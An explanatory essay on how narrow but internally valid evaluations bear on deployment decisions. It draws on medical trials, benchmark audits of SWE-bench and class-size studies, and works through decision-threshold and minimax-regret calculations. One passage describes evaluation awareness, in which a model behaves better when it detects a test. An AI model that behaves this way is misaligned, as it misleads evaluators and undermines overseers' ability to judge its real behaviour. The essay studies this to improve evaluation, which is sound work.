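# Can sound but narrow evaluations justify deployment decisions?

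## What makes an evaluation sound, and what makes it narrow

An evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what something does, such as a drug, a teaching method or an AI model. Governments, hospitals, schools and companies use evaluations to decide whether to deploy something, meaning to put it into use at scale. The evaluation nearly always covers less than the decision does. Doctors may follow a few thousand patients for a year or two before a drug is approved, and then people of other ages, with other illnesses, take it for decades. So a study can be right about everything it examined and still not support the decision.

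Rothwell (2006) wrote in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* that a randomised controlled trial (an experiment in which chance decides who gets the treatment) must rule out bias, but that clinicians can use the result only if it also applies to a definable group of patients in a particular setting. He added that clinicians criticised trials for failing this second requirement more often than for anything else, yet journals, funders and regulators seemed to give it low priority.

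The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has made the logical point behind this complaint. *Randomised trials in context* describes her argument that a successful trial gives good evidence that the treatment helped some participants, but that concluding it will help people in another population requires further evidence.

### A reading app in one town

In a hypothetical study, researchers test whether an app improves children's reading. They recruit 200 nine-year-olds in one town and toss a coin for each child to decide who gets the app. After eight weeks, every child sits a 60-word vocabulary test, and the markers do not know who used the app. The app group gets six more words right on average, far more than chance would produce. Most of these children also say they enjoy reading more. An education ministry must decide whether to buy the app for every primary school in the country.

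The study is *sound*, meaning that its conclusion holds for the people, tasks and conditions it examined. Methodologists call this internal validity. It comes mainly from the coin toss, which leaves the app as the only systematic difference between the two groups. Even with the coin toss, the comparison would no longer isolate the app's effect if the children without the app had borrowed their friends' tablets, or if the maker had changed the app halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the same two faults in experiments with AI: people in the comparison group secretly use a model, or the developer updates the model mid-study.

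The study is also *narrow*, meaning that it covers only part of the people, tasks, conditions, outcomes or time span that the decision concerns. How narrow a study is therefore depends on the decision. This one is hardly narrow for a head teacher in the same town who wants to give the app to next year's nine-year-olds, but it is very narrow for the ministry, whose decision concerns every primary school in the country. The people, uses and conditions that a decision will affect are its *target setting*, and a result *transfers* if it also holds there. The usual technical name for transfer is external validity, which epidemiologists divide into generalisability and transportability. As *Transporting* defines the terms, generalisability concerns the wider population from which the researchers drew their sample (the town's other nine-year-olds), and transportability concerns a population that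 is partly or wholly different (children in another region).

Narrowness does damage only if what the evaluation left out changes the effect. Suppose the app adds eight words for weak readers and three for strong ones, and that 60% of the children in the trial are weak readers. The average gain is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 words. If only 20% of children nationally are weak readers, the national gain is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 words. The figure of six is correct for the town but overstates the national benefit by half. A statistician can correct for this only if the trial included both groups, if somebody recorded which children were in each, and if each group gains as much elsewhere as it did in the trial. No such correction would be needed if all the tablets in the trial had been blue and schools elsewhere used black ones. Judging which differences change the effect takes knowledge of the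 subject. Rothwell made the same point when he wrote that judging external validity requires clinical rather than statistical expertise.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, calls for both internal and external validity in tests of those models. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. Developers can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and proof that the test questions did not leak into the model's training. External validity means that the results indicate how the model behaves outside the test. The code suggests that developers show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

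### Six ways of being narrow

The reading trial falls short of the ministry's decision in six respects.

| Respect | What the trial covered | What the decision concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Recognising single words | Reading stories, instructions and textbooks |
| People | 200 nine-year-olds in one town | All primary pupils |
| Conditions | New tablets, researchers on hand | Old tablets, one busy teacher |
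| Outcomes | Vocabulary and enjoyment | Also lost maths time, tired eyes, cost |
| Time span | Eight weeks | Several years |
| Source of data | For enjoyment, the children's own word | Whether children pick up more books |

The gap in people is easy to miss because the word "randomised" suggests that the participants are representative. The children in the trial were assigned the app by coin toss, but they were not randomly chosen to join the trial. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that random assignment makes the comparison fair, but only random sampling makes the participants representative. Clinical trials can almost never sample at random, since they enrol patients who come to the clinic and meet the entry criteria. Evaluations therefore need a separate check of *sample composition*, meaning who or what the researchers studied and how they came to include them. In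 AI, this includes which version of the model they tested. A developer may have versions with different tools or weaker safeguards, and testing one does not establish how the others would behave.

A treatment's effect usually depends on the conditions in which it is used. *When randomization is not enough*, a discussion of heart-drug trials that reached different conclusions, gives the example of antibiotics, which cure an infection only if the bacteria are susceptible. AI adds the difficulty of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

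It is easy to confuse an evaluation's tasks, which are what the participants (or the model) do, with its outcomes, which are what the researchers record. Testers might put a chatbot through a wide range of conversations but record only whether its answers were correct. The tasks would then be broad but the outcomes narrow, and the testers would not learn whether people came to depend on the chatbot.

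*Self-report* is evidence that consists of what people, or AI models, say about their own state, performance or experience. Sometimes it is the best evidence available, as when patients describe their pain. But a child who says she reads more may be honestly mistaken, or may want to please the researcher. Observation, such as a count of her library loans, would help check her answer. Checking is probably even more important with an AI model, because its account of its own reasons is another output that testers have to explain.

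### When the score measures the wrong thing

Even a study whose participants match the target setting perfectly can have weak *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks it into several checks. The test should look like a reasonable measure of the property, its tasks should represent all the important aspects of that property, and its scores should correlate only with those of tests that measure similar things.

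Suppose the reading app drills the same 60 words that appear on the vocabulary test. Scores would rise in this town and in any other, so the result transfers, but it lacks construct validity because the children don't read any better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a well-established effect on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". Now suppose instead that the test is an excellent measure of reading and the children in the trial did improve, but only because the researchers were there to help. Construct validity is fine in this case, but the result doesn't transfer. Testing the app in more towns would expose this second problem but not the first.

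SWE-bench Verified is an example of a sound but narrow evaluation in AI. It is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and for some time it was a standard measure of how well models write software. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a real fault and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. A model that scores 80% has passed the tests on 400 problems, but it would be a mistake to read that score as a measure of its skill at software engineering.

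OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and gave it up in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. One hidden test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. Such flaws lower scores. OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the answers in training, which raises scores. For certain tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem.

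METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the same benchmark's automatic scores with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human repairs that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled the AI results to that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault.

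The gap has nothing to do with transfer, because these were the same repairs to the same projects. Transfer matters to a separate question, whether the models would do as well on a bank's private code in another language. METR notes that the models had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to revise after criticism. The newest model tested dates from 2025. METR does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what models can do, and it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing them.

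Replacing a weak measure is harder than it sounds. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, as it reported in *Separating signal from noise*.

A narrow or imperfect test can still provide useful evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This is reasonable evidence that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but the same result is poor evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by several of the same researchers, advises policymakers to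 ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The reading trial supports the claim that, among these nine-year-olds, eight weeks with the app added six words out of 60 compared with having no app, but any broader claim needs more evidence.

### The vocabulary of AI evaluation

The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes a narrow sense, tests of the model and its outputs, from a broad one that also includes studies of the model in use and its effects on people. Most evidence available before a release is narrow in this sense. It comes from an *evaluation suite*, a set of tests that the developer runs on the model, sometimes with outside testers. The suite may include benchmarks, simulated tasks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A *clean result* is a test run in which nobody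 observed harmful behaviour.

Developers publish the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. The EU code requires a similar document, the Model Report, which a developer must send to the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can do without them if the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one, or if the developer made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and could not.

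Many test results matter because of a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A policy might say that a model able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon needs tighter protection against misuse and theft. (A decision threshold, by contrast, is the probability of serious harm above which going ahead is worse than holding back.) Developers who sign the EU code must write such a policy before release and include what triggers an evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Thresholds are often loosely worded. Many refer to increasing human abilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI help, so two honest testers could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

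An *uplift trial* addresses part of this by comparing people who work with an AI model to people who work without it, much as the reading trial compares children with and without the app. A benchmark can show that a model answers laboratory questions correctly, but only an experiment with people can show whether a novice gets further with the answers. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any gain in human performance as uplift, while the British government's AI institute has used the term for help to people with harmful aims. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human participants.

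### Why researchers choose to study so little

Much of the narrowness in evaluations is deliberate, and the main reason is control. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* argues that, for a new treatment, it may be more important to establish first that it has any effect under ideal conditions. Pragmatic trials, which are closer to routine care, can follow once the treatment is better established. This order makes sense because if the treatment has no real effect in the first trial, there is no effect to carry over to routine care. Tight control helps make the trial sound, but it also makes the trial less like ordinary life.

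Careful checking also tends to narrow an evaluation because it takes so much expert time. For the SWE-bench audit, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems. That took more than 800 reviews and covered about a quarter of one benchmark. METR's maintainers covered three of the 12 projects, and METR had them review only half of the human repairs to save time.

Some studies would be unethical to run. *Description, prediction and causation* lists ethical limits on what researchers may manipulate among the well-known restrictions on experiments, and in AI these limits apply to the outcomes that matter most. Researchers may not ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus with a model's help, so they substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Time is another constraint. A developer may replace a model before a long trial of it ends, outside testers usually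 get limited time and access, and a broader study that reports after the release cannot inform the decision to release.

Eight decisions show what people did with evidence of this kind. Four come from education and medicine (class sizes in Tennessee and California, hormone therapy, MDMA-assisted therapy, and the first COVID-19 vaccine), and four come from AI (OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview). Together they cover all six ways an evaluation can be narrow, and they differ widely in how much harm a wrong decision could do.

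## When evidence is good enough to act on

How sure a decision maker needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a health service is considering whether to offer its patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. If the chatbot is safe, offering it brings a gain, G. If it is harmful, meaning that its advice would seriously injure people, offering it brings a loss, L. Holding back counts as zero, so G and L measure how much better or worse off people would be than without the chatbot. Call the probability that the chatbot is harmful p. The expected value of going ahead is then

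(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is above zero only if p is below G/(G + L). That fraction is the decision threshold.

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the benefit would be good, then G = 1 and L = 99, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. With a loss of only 9 the threshold would be 10%, and with a loss of 999 it would be 0.1%. So two people can agree about everything in a study and still disagree about the decision, because they disagree about how bad the harm would be. A larger gain raises the threshold. In an epidemic, for example, where holding back leaves people to fall ill, G may be 11 instead of 1. With L still at 99, the threshold is then 11/110, or 10%.

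The rule behind the formula is to choose the action with the higher expected value. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied it to someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. Skating is therefore the better choice if the risk of the ice breaking is below 50%, and he puts that risk at 20%, so he should skate. Jeffrey pointed out that the rule doesn't need exact values for the outcomes, since only their ratios affect the choice.

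### A sound trial that may not transfer

Before any study, the health service's experts put the risk that the chatbot is harmful at 10%, far above the 1% threshold. The service then runs a sound trial in one city and finds no serious harm. If that result transfers to the rest of the country, the risk is down to 0.5%, which is low enough. But the patients in the trial were fairly young and had a nurse nearby, and the experts see only an 80% chance that the result transfers. If it doesn't, the trial has no bearing on the rest of the country, where the risk is still 10%. The overall risk is

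0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.4% + 2% = 2.4%.

That is more than twice the threshold, and going ahead would have an expected value of 0.976 × 1 − 0.024 × 99 = −1.4.

A bigger trial in the same city would not lower the risk enough. Even a perfect trial, one that removed all doubt about patients like those who took part, would eliminate only the 0.4%. The remaining 2%, which is double the threshold, comes entirely from the chance that the result doesn't transfer. To get the risk below 1%, the service would have to raise the probability of transfer to about 95% with the trial it has, or to more than 90% with a perfect one.

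Even a trial that doesn't fully transfer usually provides some evidence, which the example harshly ignores. A chatbot that confuses two drug names, for instance, will probably do so in every city. If the trial lowered the estimated risk from 10% to 5% even if its results don't transfer, the overall risk would be 0.4% + 1% = 1.4%, which is still too high. The decision would change only if the 5% fell to about 3%.

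The 80% is the weakest number in the calculation, because the trial contains no data on the people it left out. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, accept that decisions about new settings are necessarily subjective. They suggest that experimenters add a section of disciplined speculation to their papers about how the treatment would work elsewhere. Such a section would at least let others see the judgement and challenge it.

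### What another study would be worth

Decision theorists measure the *value of information* by how much it would raise the expected value of the best decision somebody could make. At a risk of 2.4%, the health service's best option is to hold back, which has a value of zero. Even if a larger trial in the same city went well, the risk would still be at least 2%, so the service would hold back whatever the result. The larger trial therefore has no value for this decision, however much more precise its results would be.

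A study of transfer is worth much more. Suppose the service could settle whether the first result transfers by trying the chatbot with older patients who have no nurse nearby. There is an 80% chance that it does. The risk would then be 0.5%, and going ahead would have an expected value of 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5. If the result doesn't transfer, the service would hold back and get zero. The study is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or two fifths of the benefit of a safe chatbot, and the service should run it if its cost plus the benefit lost to delay is less than that.

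Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) developed a general method for this kind of choice. It applies when a researcher can run only local experiments and must fill the gaps with outside evidence that may be biased to an unknown degree. The researcher can use it to decide which quantities to measure by experiment, how many participants to devote to each, and how much weight to give the outside evidence.

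Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models. He writes that information is formally valueless if it changes nobody's actions, so an evaluation needs a framework, in company policy or law, for what firms must do with the results. He is just as critical of people who dismiss evaluations for being imperfect, since the first data point is usually the most valuable.

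### Releasing to a few people first

A health service can often start small, by offering the chatbot to 5% of patients and watching what happens, whereas a skater, as Jeffrey remarked, can't arrange to fall only partly through the ice. Whether a limited rollout helps depends on how the harm arises.

Suppose first that harm is proportional to exposure. The pilot then brings 5% of the gain, 0.05, and 5% of the loss, 4.95. Because both shrink by the same proportion, the threshold is still 1% (0.05/(0.05 + 4.95)), and a risk of 2.4% is too high to justify the pilot.

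Now suppose that harm shows early, and that staff read patients' complaints every day and can switch the chatbot off within an hour. The loss from a harmful chatbot would then be 1 instead of 4.95. This raises the threshold to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or 4.8%, and the pilot passes. It would have failed this threshold before the city trial, when the risk was 10%. A trial can therefore justify a small release even if it is too narrow to justify a national one.

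The 4.8% is cautious because it counts only the gains and losses during the pilot and leaves out what the service would learn. If the pilot is certain to expose a harmful chatbot, seeing no harm shows that the chatbot is safe, and the service can release it to everyone else. But if the pilot would expose only half of harmful chatbots, seeing no harm lowers the risk from 2.4% to about 1.2%, which is still above the threshold for a full release. Slow harms are the most likely to be missed. If patients gradually stop consulting their doctors, it may be years before anyone notices.

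For some products, a pilot is no safer than a full release. If a determined criminal could get into the pilot and cause the whole loss of 99, the threshold would fall to 0.05/99.05, or about 0.05%, a twentieth of what it was. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, however quickly the harm appears. So the case for starting small depends on evidence that somebody would notice the harm in time and could stop it. A developer or health service should have to provide that evidence separately.

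### When nobody can put a number on transfer

When no one can defend 80%, or any other probability, one rule to use is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an action achieves and what the decision maker could have achieved had they known the truth. If the health service knows nothing about the risk, and harm is proportional to exposure, three of its options compare as follows.

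| Choice | Regret if the chatbot is safe | Regret if it is harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Offer it to 1% of patients | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Offer it to everybody | 0 | 99 | 99 |

Offering the chatbot to 1% of patients comes out best, though it hardly improves on holding back.

The better-known cautious rule, *maximin*, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) considers decisions in which even unlimited data might not reveal the better option. It proves that, in a large class of these problems, maximin means keeping the status quo whatever the data show, which makes any study pointless. Minimax regret avoids this because it also counts the benefits people lose by not acting. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making*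 (2019), minimax regret is appealing because the largest regret measures how much a lack of knowledge harms the decision.

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, applied the minimax regret rule to experiments whose participants may come from an unrepresentative part of the population, so that even a large sample can mislead. He had solved a simple version in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (2007). In that version, outcomes run from 0 to 1, the experiment can reach only a share s of the people the decision will affect, and nobody knows anything about how the others would respond.

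Suppose the experiment can reach 80% of the population (s = 0.8), and the treatment makes no difference on average among them. Among the remaining 20%, it might raise every outcome from 0 to 1 or lower every outcome from 1 to 0, so its average effect on the whole population lies between −0.2 and +0.2. Treating everybody or treating nobody risks a regret of 0.2, while treating a randomly chosen half limits the regret to 0.1. In general the limit is (1 − s)/2, and Stoye proved that no sample size or choice of rule can bring worst-case regret below it. More surprisingly, he proved that a finite sample reaches this limit exactly, so adding participants beyond that point doesn't reduce worst-case regret. If the experiment can reach only half of the population or less, every sample size gives the same worst-case regret. If the decision maker can't put any lower bound on s, minimizing worst-case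 regret is compatible with ignoring the data altogether.

This describes the worst case over everything the experiment might find, and some findings would still justify treating everyone. An average gain of 0.25 among the 80%, for example, adds 0.2 to the population's average, which is enough to offset even the worst possible effect on everybody else. Stoye also found that for any given sample size, a small enough unreachable share doesn't change the best rule. A large effect or a small gap in coverage can therefore justify acting without estimating the probability of transfer.

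Assuming we know nothing about the missing people is also extreme. Montiel Olea and his co-authors consider a country that wants to adopt a policy other countries have tried. They assume that similar countries respond similarly, with a known limit on how much their responses differ, which gives a range for the effect at home. If the whole range is above zero, their preferred rule is to adopt the policy for everybody. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the rule may be to expose only part of the population. But when the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules are optimal under minimax regret, and they can lead to different policies on the same data.

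The statistician Herman Chernoff raised another objection in 1954. Adding an undesirable option to the list can change which of the other options minimax regret favours, which seems irrational. *Econometrics For Decision Making* answers that this never leads anyone to pick an option that is worse than another in every respect. That reply may be sufficient, but a health service would still have to justify its list of options.

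### Whether scientists should judge what is enough

Both approaches start from somebody's reading of the evidence. Philosophers have long argued over whether scientists can provide one without making value judgements. The argument that they can't is the argument from *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, put it roughly like this:

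1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists.

Rudner compared two hypotheses, one that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and another that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would demand more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. The fourth premise, which expresses the decision threshold in words, is hard to dispute.

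Jeffrey attacked the first premise. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The probability that the whole batch is safe may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, yet too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, her decision will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the doctor and the vet to apply their own thresholds.

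Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which itself requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability. His view also fits poorly with ordinary science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities to them.

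Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made the problem more concrete by looking at choices researchers make long before they report a result. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists read the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. In 1990, seven experts disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that reading. Calling every borderline case cancer tends to exaggerate the danger and burden industry, and calling them all harmless tends to put the public at risk. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

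Douglas argues that a scientist who has to make a doubtful call should consider the consequences of getting it wrong, because the regulator will see only the final figure and can't reconsider the calls behind it. She does not claim that values are evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless gives no reason to believe that it is. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend the argument as it applies to risk assessment. They concede that critics have refuted some versions of it, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

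Jeffrey's advice works for narrow evaluations up to a point. Researchers can report the two parts of the risk separately: 0.5% if the result transfers, and an 80% chance that it does. Services can then use the same figures whether they put the loss at 9 or at 99. But no measurement determines the 80%. A researcher who writes 95% instead lowers the overall risk to just under 1% and in effect approves the chatbot. Douglas's concern applies most strongly to that number, so whoever supplies it should give reasons and a plausible range.

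### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof matters only when people can't agree on the risk, the gain or the loss. If they agree, "release unless shown to be harmful" and "hold back unless shown to be safe" lead to the same choice, whether the risk is above or below the 1% threshold. But if experts can say only that the risk is between 0.2% and 5%, the chatbot is released under the first rule and held back under the second.

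Governments face an "evidence dilemma" with AI, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it notes that several companies released models in 2025 but added safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

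Many people want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view before arguing against it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the risk from highly general AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. This is a serious objection to the threshold formula, because anyone can imagine a larger L, and a large enough L brings the threshold so close to zero that no evidence could justify a release.

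Casper and his co-authors reply that the evidence is biased. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before, and companies choose what to disclose. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also spent years calling for more proof to delay regulation. That history is a reason to look at who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that any given request is wrong.

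More usefully, they distinguish between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with a system, for instance by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or obtain an outside risk assessment. They grant that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they argue that it doesn't justify postponing a reporting rule, because a mistaken reporting rule creates some paperwork, while the reports help supply the missing evidence.

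This fits the threshold formula, which requires less certainty when a mistake would do little harm. It also makes some of the disagreement unnecessary, since Newsom and Casado could in principle support a reporting rule to get the evidence they want. Critics object that such rules burden developers and may lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and his co-authors answer that major developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments and staged releases. They add that if heavier regulation did follow, it would be because the new information had persuaded lawmakers. They may be wrong to treat the burden as negligible, since an outside assessment of a large model takes scarce expert time. Manheim's condition also applies here, so a government that collects the reports must already have decided what it would do differently after reading them.

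## A sound trial in a different setting: class sizes in Tennessee and California

In 1985, Tennessee's legislature was considering smaller classes for the state's youngest pupils. Earlier findings conflicted on whether they helped, and the change would be expensive, so state representative Steve Cobb asked for a well-designed study first. The resulting study, Project STAR (Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio), ran from 1985 to 1989 and cost about $12 million, including a further year of analysis. It followed children from kindergarten, at about age five, to the end of third grade.

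*The State of Tennessee's Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio (STAR) Project*, the technical report by Word, Johnston and colleagues (1990), describes how researchers randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with a full-time aide. Every school had all three kinds, so differences between schools could not explain differences between class types. In the first year, 6,328 children in 79 schools took part. Others joined later, and the economists Krueger and Whitmore put the eventual total at 11,600.

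At the end of kindergarten, the small classes scored 6.9 points higher than the regular ones in mathematics and 6.2 points higher in reading. Aides made little difference. *Does a successful experiment lead to successful policy?*, a study of what Tennessee did with the results, puts STAR's effect at nearly 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. By third grade, 25 of the 32 classes with the best reading scores were small, although only about two fifths of all classes were.

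The trial had some flaws. After complaints from parents and reports of discipline problems, the researchers reshuffled pupils between the regular classes and those with aides at the end of kindergarten. Also, 34 of the 329 classes fell outside their intended size, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. Neither problem seriously weakens the comparison between small and larger classes.

STAR was narrower in which schools could take part. Tennessee invited every school system, and about 180 schools expressed interest, but only about 100 had the 57 kindergarten pupils needed to fill three classes. The researchers chose 79, with a mix of inner-city, suburban, urban and rural schools. The state paid for extra teachers, but school systems had to provide any extra classrooms, and every teacher had to be certified for the grade. The trial therefore included only schools that already had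 room for small classes and could staff them with certified teachers.

Even within Tennessee, the effect of small classes depended on the setting. *STAR Technical Report Part II* records that they had an advantage of 10 to 14 points on some first-grade tests in most areas, but little or none in rural schools.

### A billion dollars in six weeks

At least 24 states have required or encouraged smaller classes in recent decades. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos 2012) reports that such laws were particularly popular after STAR. California's was the largest. *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher 2002), the final report of the official evaluation, describes its origins. The state's fourth graders had tied for last place in reading among 39 states, and its elementary classes were the largest in the country. An economic boom had also brought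 in tax revenue that the state had to spend mainly on schools. Politics also played a part, because money set aside for smaller classes stayed out of the general funds that teachers' unions could bargain over.

California legislators studied the Tennessee results, and the governor signed a law to reduce class sizes in July 1996, six weeks before most schools reopened. The state paid districts $650 a year for each pupil from kindergarten to third grade in a class of 20 or fewer. The first year cost about $1 billion. By the end of that year, 88% of first graders and 57% of second graders were in smaller classes.

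| | Tennessee's trial | California's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | 13 to 17 pupils | 20 or fewer |
| Larger classes | 22 to 25 pupils | 29 on average before the law |
| Pupils in the first year | 6,328 | Almost 1 million |
| Teachers | All certified | 12.5% not fully certified by the second year |
| Classrooms | Schools had to have room | About 18,000 more needed |
| Hispanic pupils | At most 6% in any school | 48% statewide in 2000–01 |

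Schools turned libraries, computer rooms and stages into classrooms. The number of teachers in these grades rose from 62,226 to 91,112 in three years, and many of the recruits lacked full certification. Before the law, only 1.8% of teachers in these grades were not fully certified. By the third year, the figure was 21.2% in the schools with the most low-income pupils and 4.3% in those with the fewest. Poorer schools often had less space, so they reduced class sizes later, when other schools had already hired many of the certified teachers.

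### What the official evaluation could conclude

In 1998, Bohrnstedt and Stecher's team could still compare third graders in smaller classes with those in larger ones. After adjusting for background, they found that 34% of pupils in smaller classes read above the national median, compared with 32% in larger classes. The gap was about three percentage points in mathematics and language. If scores follow a bell curve, the reading difference is roughly 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of STAR's effect. All groups in California gained about equally, whereas in Tennessee minority and inner-city pupils had gained two to three times as much as others. A smaller advantage remained in fourth grade, after the California pupils had returned to larger classes.

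California's program was a weaker test of small classes than Tennessee's trial. For the 1997–98 school year, districts had until February to reduce class sizes, so some children may have spent only a few months in a smaller class before the tests. By 2001, nearly every class was small, which left no comparison group.

The evaluators then looked for schools whose pupils had spent different numbers of years in small classes. In one group of schools, three successive cohorts had small classes from first to third grade. In the other group, the first cohort did not have small classes in first grade, but the next two did. If the extra year helped, third-grade mathematics scores should have risen more from the first cohort to the second in the second group of schools than in the first. They rose by 8.6 points in the second group and 10.3 in the first.

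However, one extra year is a poor test of a programme meant to last four. California also had no statewide scores from before the programme, and it never tested pupils in kindergarten or first grade. It introduced new teaching standards and ended most bilingual education during the same period, so nobody could tell how much of the general rise in scores came from smaller classes. Bohrnstedt and Stecher called their results inconclusive but also concluded that the programme had "at best a small positive effect" on achievement. "Inconclusive" fits the evidence better. The evaluation didn't measure pupils' motivation or social skills, which smaller classes might also have improved.

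### Causes need supporting conditions

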